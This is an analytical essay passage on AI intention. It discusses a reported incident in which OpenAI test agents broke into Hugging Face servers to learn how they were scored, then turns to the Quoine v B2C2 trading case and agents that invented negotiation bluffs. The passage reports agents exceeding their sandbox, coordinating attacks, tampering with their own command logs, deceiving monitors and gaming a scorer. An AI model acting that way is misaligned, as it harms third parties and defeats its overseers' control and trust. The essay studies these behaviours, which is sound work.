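The classifier labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' runs as the main motive for about 30%. These categories overlap because the record of another run could contain a solution, clues about the scoring, or both.

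The agents' behaviour after the break-in is weaker evidence. The agent that had organised much of the work on the scorer hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test itself. It seemed to lose interest once the agents it had sent to look found no connection. This would be expected if the break-in was only a means to an end, but the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

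OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which seems to contradict the investigators. Both motives were probably present, and both served the aim of passing. An agent still looking for a legitimate-looking way to get its flag could have used a stolen solution. For agents that already had the flag, wanting to learn about the scorer is the better explanation. But some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One of the attack's main coordinators wrote that even if previous agents had all failed, their logs might contain something new. So "they wanted to know how they were being scored" is a good summary of the motive, although not every attacker had worked out a plan to that end.

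### What nobody could test

The obvious experiment would be to tell an agent that only the flag counted. If it then handed in the flag and left Hugging Face alone, its belief about the scorer had motivated the attack. If it continued the attack, it must have had some other motive. Anthropic ran tests like this by replaying its models' transcripts with changed evidence. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do so with the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident.

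OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. The attack may therefore have depended heavily on how OpenAI set up the test. But the comparison changed several things at once, so it didn't isolate the effect of what the agents believed about the scorer.

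In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also altered the record of its own commands. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. These alterations do limited damage to the evidence about motive, because the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and showed no interest in changing their written reasoning. One even suggested that its thoughts might not be logged. The agents therefore had little reason to tailor that reasoning to a reader. The reasoning could still be incomplete, since models in the hint experiments often left out what had influenced their answers.

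A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigators, and other runs of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them, and they didn't have time to check the classification of the 100 agents carefully.

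The numbers in the table are therefore less reliable than the finding that agents already had the flag. That finding doesn't depend on how a model classified the agents' reasons, and OpenAI reported it too. We can tell from the evidence what mainly drove the attack, but often not why a particular agent joined.

### The quarrel over "wanted"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay describing the agents as a series of AI "civilizations", and many readers objected. Gizmodo quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who replied that "the model did not want to escape" and that such language distracts from the real problem, which is that racing each other pushes AI companies to neglect security.

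The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends intentional language on the grounds that it describes behaviour compactly and yields testable counterfactuals. The Hugging Face attack illustrates both. "They thought the scorer would read their transcripts" explains thousands of messages, the hunt for other agents' records and the refusal to look at flags. It also lets us predict that the agents would have stopped if they had learned the truth. A list of the calculations inside the network would be far longer, and nobody could use it to make that prediction.

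Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, likewise argues that treating agents as human-like is a better way to predict them. *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) considers it vanishingly unlikely that AI systems are sentient, but largely agrees that avoiding human terms at all costs is now the greater danger. It compares this attitude to Milton Friedman's view that an economic theory's assumptions can be unrealistic as long as its predictions are good.

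Eryk Salvaggio, in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (2026), doesn't want to ban such language. He often asks what a model is trying to do, and thinks Dennett's intentional and design stances should be used together. He objects to the "radical" view that the intentional stance gives the only explanation worth having. That view makes a system seem to come from nowhere, and leaves out the people who chose how to build it, along with their responsibility.

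OpenAI's account of its choices supports this objection. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and some training runs had rewarded cheating and the use of improvised channels between agents. It then ran the model without the usual safeguards on tasks that may have been impossible. One team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, and in June on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop a run in which agents were using a message board. The false belief about the scorer explains why agents with the flag didn't hand it in, but not why they so rarely gave up, why they were so ready to work together or why nobody stopped them.

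These two explanations are compatible. The agents would probably have left Hugging Face alone if they had known how the test was scored, or if OpenAI had trained them to stop when a task was impossible. An investigator needs to know both what the agents were looking for and how their training contributed to the break-in.

Describing the agents' intentions carefully even supports part of what Catalini said. The agents left their isolated environment in order to pass a test, and there is little sign that they wanted to escape for its own sake, so the claim that they "wanted to escape" confuses a means with an aim.

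There is still disagreement about what successful prediction proves. Salvaggio warns against treating a model's answers as evidence that it has a mind with beliefs. On Dennett's stronger view from 1981, reliable prediction would be enough to make the model a believer. The incident can't settle the disagreement, because both sides could make the same predictions about it.

### Extending a plot

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra make a different objection. When a plan keeps meeting setbacks, people can step back and ask whether it makes sense. If they decide to go on, the plan becomes their own and they are responsible for it. Archer and Suhendra argue that language models can't step back in this way. They call the models "plot extenders" because the models continue whatever story the earlier text began and treat each setback as one more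 obstacle.

This description fits much of the attack well. The agents had the right answer, but they spent days building larger and larger projects on an assumption about the scorer that they hadn't checked. According to OpenAI, this work did not improve their scores.

Some agents, though, did seem to question the plan. One read that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers, called it clearly unethical and refused to join. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset but worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board, where a third agent vetoed the idea. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were extending a different plot, about an AI that behaves well. But if every possible response counts as extending a plot, no behaviour could show that the theory is wrong. They would need to say what behaviour would count as a model questioning its plan.

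Their argument is also more about responsibility than intention. They accept that people, too, can carry out other people's plans without thinking. A clerk who shreds documents because everyone else in the office is doing so hasn't made the plan his own, but he still shreds them intentionally.

### The model, the run or the character

So far "the agents" has meant the separate runs, each with its own transcript and task. One could instead treat the research model as a single agent, active in hundreds of places at once. All its runs used the same network, and the model had tendencies, such as persistence, that help explain what the runs did.

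But the runs didn't share one set of beliefs or plans. One run could know about a discovery that another hadn't read about yet. Some joined the attack and others refused. They asked each other questions, accidentally impersonated each other and eventually began to sign their messages to show who had sent them. If the model were the agent, it would have decided both to attack and not to attack. It seems better to say that the model had the tendencies and each run had its own intentions, much as two people can have the same temperament but different plans.

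A run is not a perfectly unified agent either. Technical faults sometimes reset a run to an earlier point, so it forgot what it had just done. One agent found messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. Like memory loss in a person, this leaves gaps in the agent's practical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the agent had no intentions before the reset.

It is also possible that the intentions belonged to a character. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of language models as playing roles, and the idea of models as plot extenders is similar. The agents wrote about a "swarm", a "collective" and "permadeath", a word from video games, so they may have been playing members of a machine rebellion drawn from fiction.

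An actor who plays a burglar on stage doesn't intend to steal anything, but if he picks the lock of a real house to make his performance more convincing, he picks it intentionally. The servers at Hugging Face were real, and the agents mostly knew that. Role-play might explain where their aims came from, but whatever chose the commands still chose them to achieve those aims.

The role-play reading would matter more if changing the role changed the behaviour. OpenAI's hundredfold drop is what one would expect whether the new instructions gave the model a different part to play or told an agent to stay within bounds. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the rules the same and remove only the dramatic language from the message board.

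### Did the group intend it?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for people to intend something together. Michael Bratman gives the example of two people painting a house. Each intends that they paint it together, partly because the other does. Their detailed plans are compatible, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the whole house red, the other plans to paint it blue, and neither will compromise, they don't share an intention to paint it.

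Some teams of agents came close to this. In one team, an agent was responsible for a shared file, which disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because that was someone else's job. The teammate looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked its teammate and left the file as it was. These agents adjusted their plans to one another, which is much more than 700 agents happening to attack the same company.

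Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on commitment. If two people are walking together and one turns back without a word, the other is entitled to complain. The agents made complaints of this kind. When one tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, another urged it to honour the commitment, and the first agent wrote that fairness was a reason to go ahead.

It is a further question whether the whole board was an agent in its own right, as a company or a court might be. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it forms its own views, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them. This takes more than majority voting. Suppose three members agree to attack only if a login works and the data would be useful:

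| Member | Does the login work? | Is the data useful? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By majority vote, the group accepts both reasons for attacking but rejects the attack. To be consistent, it needs a procedure, such as voting only on the two reasons and acting on the result. It might then attack even though two of its three members had concluded that it shouldn't, so the group's decision would be more than a summary of its members' decisions.

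The board had the beginnings of such procedures, since agents could call for a pause or veto a plan. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and others ignored requests to pause. The most active organiser gave out only about a tenth of all assignments. The attack also faded after its main coordinators stopped running, whereas a company usually survives the loss of its managers. The board still had some continuity, because the agent that founded it passed its notes to a successor. It seems reasonable to say that teams on the board shared intentions, but "the swarm wanted" is mostly shorthand for what many of its members wanted.

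### Agents that risked their own runs

Some agents took part in experiments that could end their run or make their own task impossible, so that others could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score would seem to have no reason to do this.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose, however, so volunteering was not much of a sacrifice. Some were nearly out of time, and others believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent had plenty of time left and hesitated, but decided its prospects were already close to nothing.

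Better evidence comes from agents that left behind a program to tell the others about the scorer after their own run ended. The program might have interfered with their result, and they would never see what it found. One agent called this altruistic. But the agent that first proposed the idea removed its program minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

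That choice is hard to explain if the model or the board was the only agent. A chess player can give up a pawn without any conflict of interest because the pawn has no interests. These runs had individual aims as well as shared ones, since they weighed their own scores against what the others would gain, and they bargained, delayed and sometimes backed out.

The agents may also have helped because of their training. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and the models may have treated requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI described one agent that doubted whether it should run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then dropped its doubts when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. One of the volunteers wrote that it should obey the collective. To find out whether such agents wanted to help or were only complying, researchers could let some of them learn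 that an experiment would be useful to the others, without anyone asking them to run it, and see whether they run it.

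## The trading program in court: whether the purpose belongs to the maker

On 19 April 2017, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold about 309 ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine, the Singapore company that ran the exchange, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether the sale was binding. That depended partly on what B2C2 had known, although nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened.

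Quoine placed most of the standing offers on its exchange itself, using a program that read prices from other exchanges. On 13 April it changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which cut the program off from the outside prices. The program stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin, and the existing offers gradually ran out. With so few offers left, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

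B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its programmer, a director named Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few offers. That was about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. When the offers ran out, the program used the fallback price, and 13 trades went through at 10 bitcoin or slightly less.

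### Whose knowledge counted

In Singapore, a court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side either knew it, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that its customers thought they were paying close to the market price, and that Boonen had chosen the fallback price to profit from errors like theirs.

Four of the five judges rejected this. They stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They therefore examined his state of mind, asking whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The judges were also willing to consider anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Otherwise a programmer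 could discover a customer's mistake, leave the program running and plead ignorance.

The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He knew the exchange might run out of offers, but he thought a sale at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might come about. The trial judge called this opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

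Anscombe's point about descriptions fits this result well. Boonen intended the program to offer ether at 10 bitcoin when it had too few other prices to go on. He didn't intend it to sell to customers whose orders came from a malfunction. The sale was therefore intentional under the first description but not the second. There is also little reason to look for a separate purpose in the program, because Boonen had typed in the disputed price for reasons he could explain.

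### The email the next morning

At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Jonathan Mance, the judge who dissented, considered this the key document. He reasoned that any reasonable trader who knew about the trades would have seen that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 saw this as soon as it looked. He would have let Quoine undo the trades.

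Mance, who wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, or believe that no sale at the fallback price could ever happen without a mistake. A firm could then keep a windfall from its program that it would have had to return if a human trader had made the same deal knowing what was going on.

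The majority answered that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, and that his alarm didn't suggest that a plan had worked. Both sides had also chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to check each deal, so asking what a human trader would have done at the last moment meant imagining an arrangement the parties hadn't made.

The majority's test is the better guide to what B2C2 meant to do, since Boonen can't have been trying to exploit a breakdown that he only learned about the next morning. Mance was more concerned with whether B2C2 could fairly keep the bitcoin. He has a strong case on that question, because B2C2 insisted on keeping it after learning of the error, and did so intentionally.

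### When nobody wrote the rule

The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count when a program isn't deterministic.

But determinism seems to be the wrong test. Developers can make a trained network always give the same output for the same input, even though nobody wrote the rule it follows. A program that chooses between two prices at random isn't deterministic, but its programmer may know exactly why it does this. Boonen's state of mind was relevant because he had chosen the price.

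A company might train a trading policy by rewarding it for profit, and the policy might learn to raise its prices tenfold whenever offers suddenly run out, because the buyers at such moments are often malfunctioning programs. If the developers never notice, they can truthfully say that they did not have the buyers' mistakes in mind. On the majority's test, nobody has then taken advantage of anyone, even though the policy profits from other people's errors. If the developers see the pattern in their records and leave the policy running, they have the relevant knowledge. But the test gives them little incentive to look, unless a court decides that they should have known.

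Agents can also come up with dishonest tactics that nobody suggested. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One AI agent had to keep the cost down and the other had to maximise revenue, but neither had instructions about tactics. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiment with little human steering and was the first to evaluate the results, so the details deserve some caution. The general finding is believable, since people often bluff when they negotiate and language models learn from what people write.

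### Goals on loan

Some philosophers would say that even an invented budget limit serves a human purpose, because a person wanted the cheaper licence. Popa makes a general argument of this kind in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Engineers often call a system autonomous if it pursues goals under changing conditions, but they don't say whose goals these are. People build AI systems to solve human problems, and any sub-goals a system sets for itself serve the larger goal its designers chose. Popa concludes that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency, in which they behave as if they were following a goal, but the goal belongs to people.

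In Popa's main example, an app monitors people's mental health. When a user's condition is unclear, the app overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises accordingly. To fully explain why it errs in that direction, one has to know both how the software works and that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

Popa uses this argument against what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap". Matthias worried that when a machine learns its own behaviour, nobody may have enough control over it to be responsible for the harm it does. One of his examples is a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Popa replies that the designers built the toy to entertain children and should have made sure it did so safely, so they are responsible for the injury, perhaps along with whoever approved the toy.

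Tom Cochrane makes a similar point about sub-goals in The Conversation's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). A footballer may have the sub-goal of running past a defender, but this means nothing without the larger goal of scoring. Cochrane argues that any sub-goals an AI agent comes up with are likewise meaningless apart from the aims people gave it.

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he considers those purposes "externally-imposed", whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks this remains true when AI systems start to pursue goals that conflict with what people want. He thinks AI systems could develop their own purposes, and he sees "tiny hints" of this development already, but people could also choose to keep them as tools.

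### Goals that nobody set

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit Cochrane's comparison fairly well. They were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could pass a test OpenAI had given them.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is harder to fit into Popa's account. Its developers wanted it to get the coin, but it wasn't running to the right as a means to that. It was like a footballer who runs past the last defender and then past the goal. The aim of scoring explains how he learned to run like that, but not what he is doing now. Popa could treat the agent's behaviour as a design failure, which seems right if the question is who should fix it. But then the developers' goal establishes only what the agent should have been doing.

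Shea's view allows for such cases, because he counts even these unwanted goals as imposed from outside. This is partly right, since the developers' rewards and levels did produce the tendency to run right. However, an outside origin isn't enough to make a goal borrowed, because people's goals have outside origins too. Evolution made us want sugar, and parents and advertisers give us many other wants that we never chose. Even if a woman became a doctor because her parents insisted, curing her patients can still be her own aim.

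A more promising difference is that living things have something at stake. Popa notes that an animal's goals can include survival and reproduction even if the animal can't represent them. Cochrane similarly traces the goals of living things to the processes that keep them alive, and thinks AI agents are unlikely to care about anything independently. A rat that never finds food will starve, but nothing comparable happens to a CoinRun agent that never finds a coin. This difference could well matter for how people should treat AI systems.

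### Having a purpose and acting on purpose

An agent without purposes of its own may still be able to act intentionally. A courier may have no idea what is in a parcel or why anyone sent it. The purpose of sending it is the customer's, but the courier still delivers it intentionally. Similarly, Anscombe's man at the pump refills the tank intentionally when he says he is only doing his job. Conversely, a bacterium may have a purpose of its own in staying alive, but it would be odd to say that it swims towards sugar intentionally.

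We can tell that the courier is climbing the stairs to deliver the parcel without knowing anything about his wages. Mele and Moser's conditions also require a plan, guidance and control, but not that the agent's aim began with the agent. A serious objection is that the courier wants the wages, so a purpose of his own lies behind the borrowed one, and an AI agent has nothing like this. Anscombe's view supports the objection, since her "What for?" questions have to end with something that the agent finds desirable. But the objection mainly concerns why the courier took the job.

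The aim of a plan can also come from one party and the means from another. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a licence cheaply, and the agent invents a budget limit and lies to the seller about it. The user wanted the low price but didn't suggest the lie, so if anyone intended to deceive the seller, it was the agent. B2C2's program was different, because Boonen had supplied both the aim and the means.

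### Judging the risk instead

Courts may be able to decide who should pay for the harm a machine does without settling whether it has intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. If liability required an intention, companies could escape it by using a program instead of a person. They propose that, where necessary, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a person's liability would depend on whether they acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

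Suppose a user asks a language model for a list of a politician's crimes, and the list includes invented ones. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable precautions, such as testing it and filtering its output, much as courts do in cases about badly designed products.

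They also explain why the law considers people's states of mind. If speakers were liable for every innocent mistake, many would keep quiet, including some with valuable things to say. A program has no freedom of speech to protect, so an objective standard does it no harm.

Presuming that agents intend whatever they could foresee is a sensible way to compensate victims, but a poor way to find out what a machine intended. The same presumption would imply that the woman at the light switch intended to wake the dog.

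Gervais and Nay dispute the premise that intention is missing. They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what goes on in someone's mind. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and hold the people behind it responsible, without punishing the machine.

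These cases show that courts can treat conduct as intentional without finding an intention in someone's mind. They aren't evidence that AI agents have intentions, since the farmer may really have been joking. In practice, the two proposals would often make the same people pay.

Gervais and Nay argue, more usefully, that an agent's behaviour affects what its developers can claim not to have expected. In another of their experiments, an agent had to build server software while files and settings kept failing. It tried one approach after another, and in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. A company that knows its agents behave like this can hardly claim to be surprised when one finds a way around a barrier. If the company deliberately avoids testing them, a court might consider it wilfully blind.

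California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on a similar idea. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and alleges that it told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

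The state is suing over what OpenAI did, so it shouldn't have to prove what the agents intended. But the complaint describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If OpenAI knew its models did this, it had more reason to expect them to get around weak safeguards.
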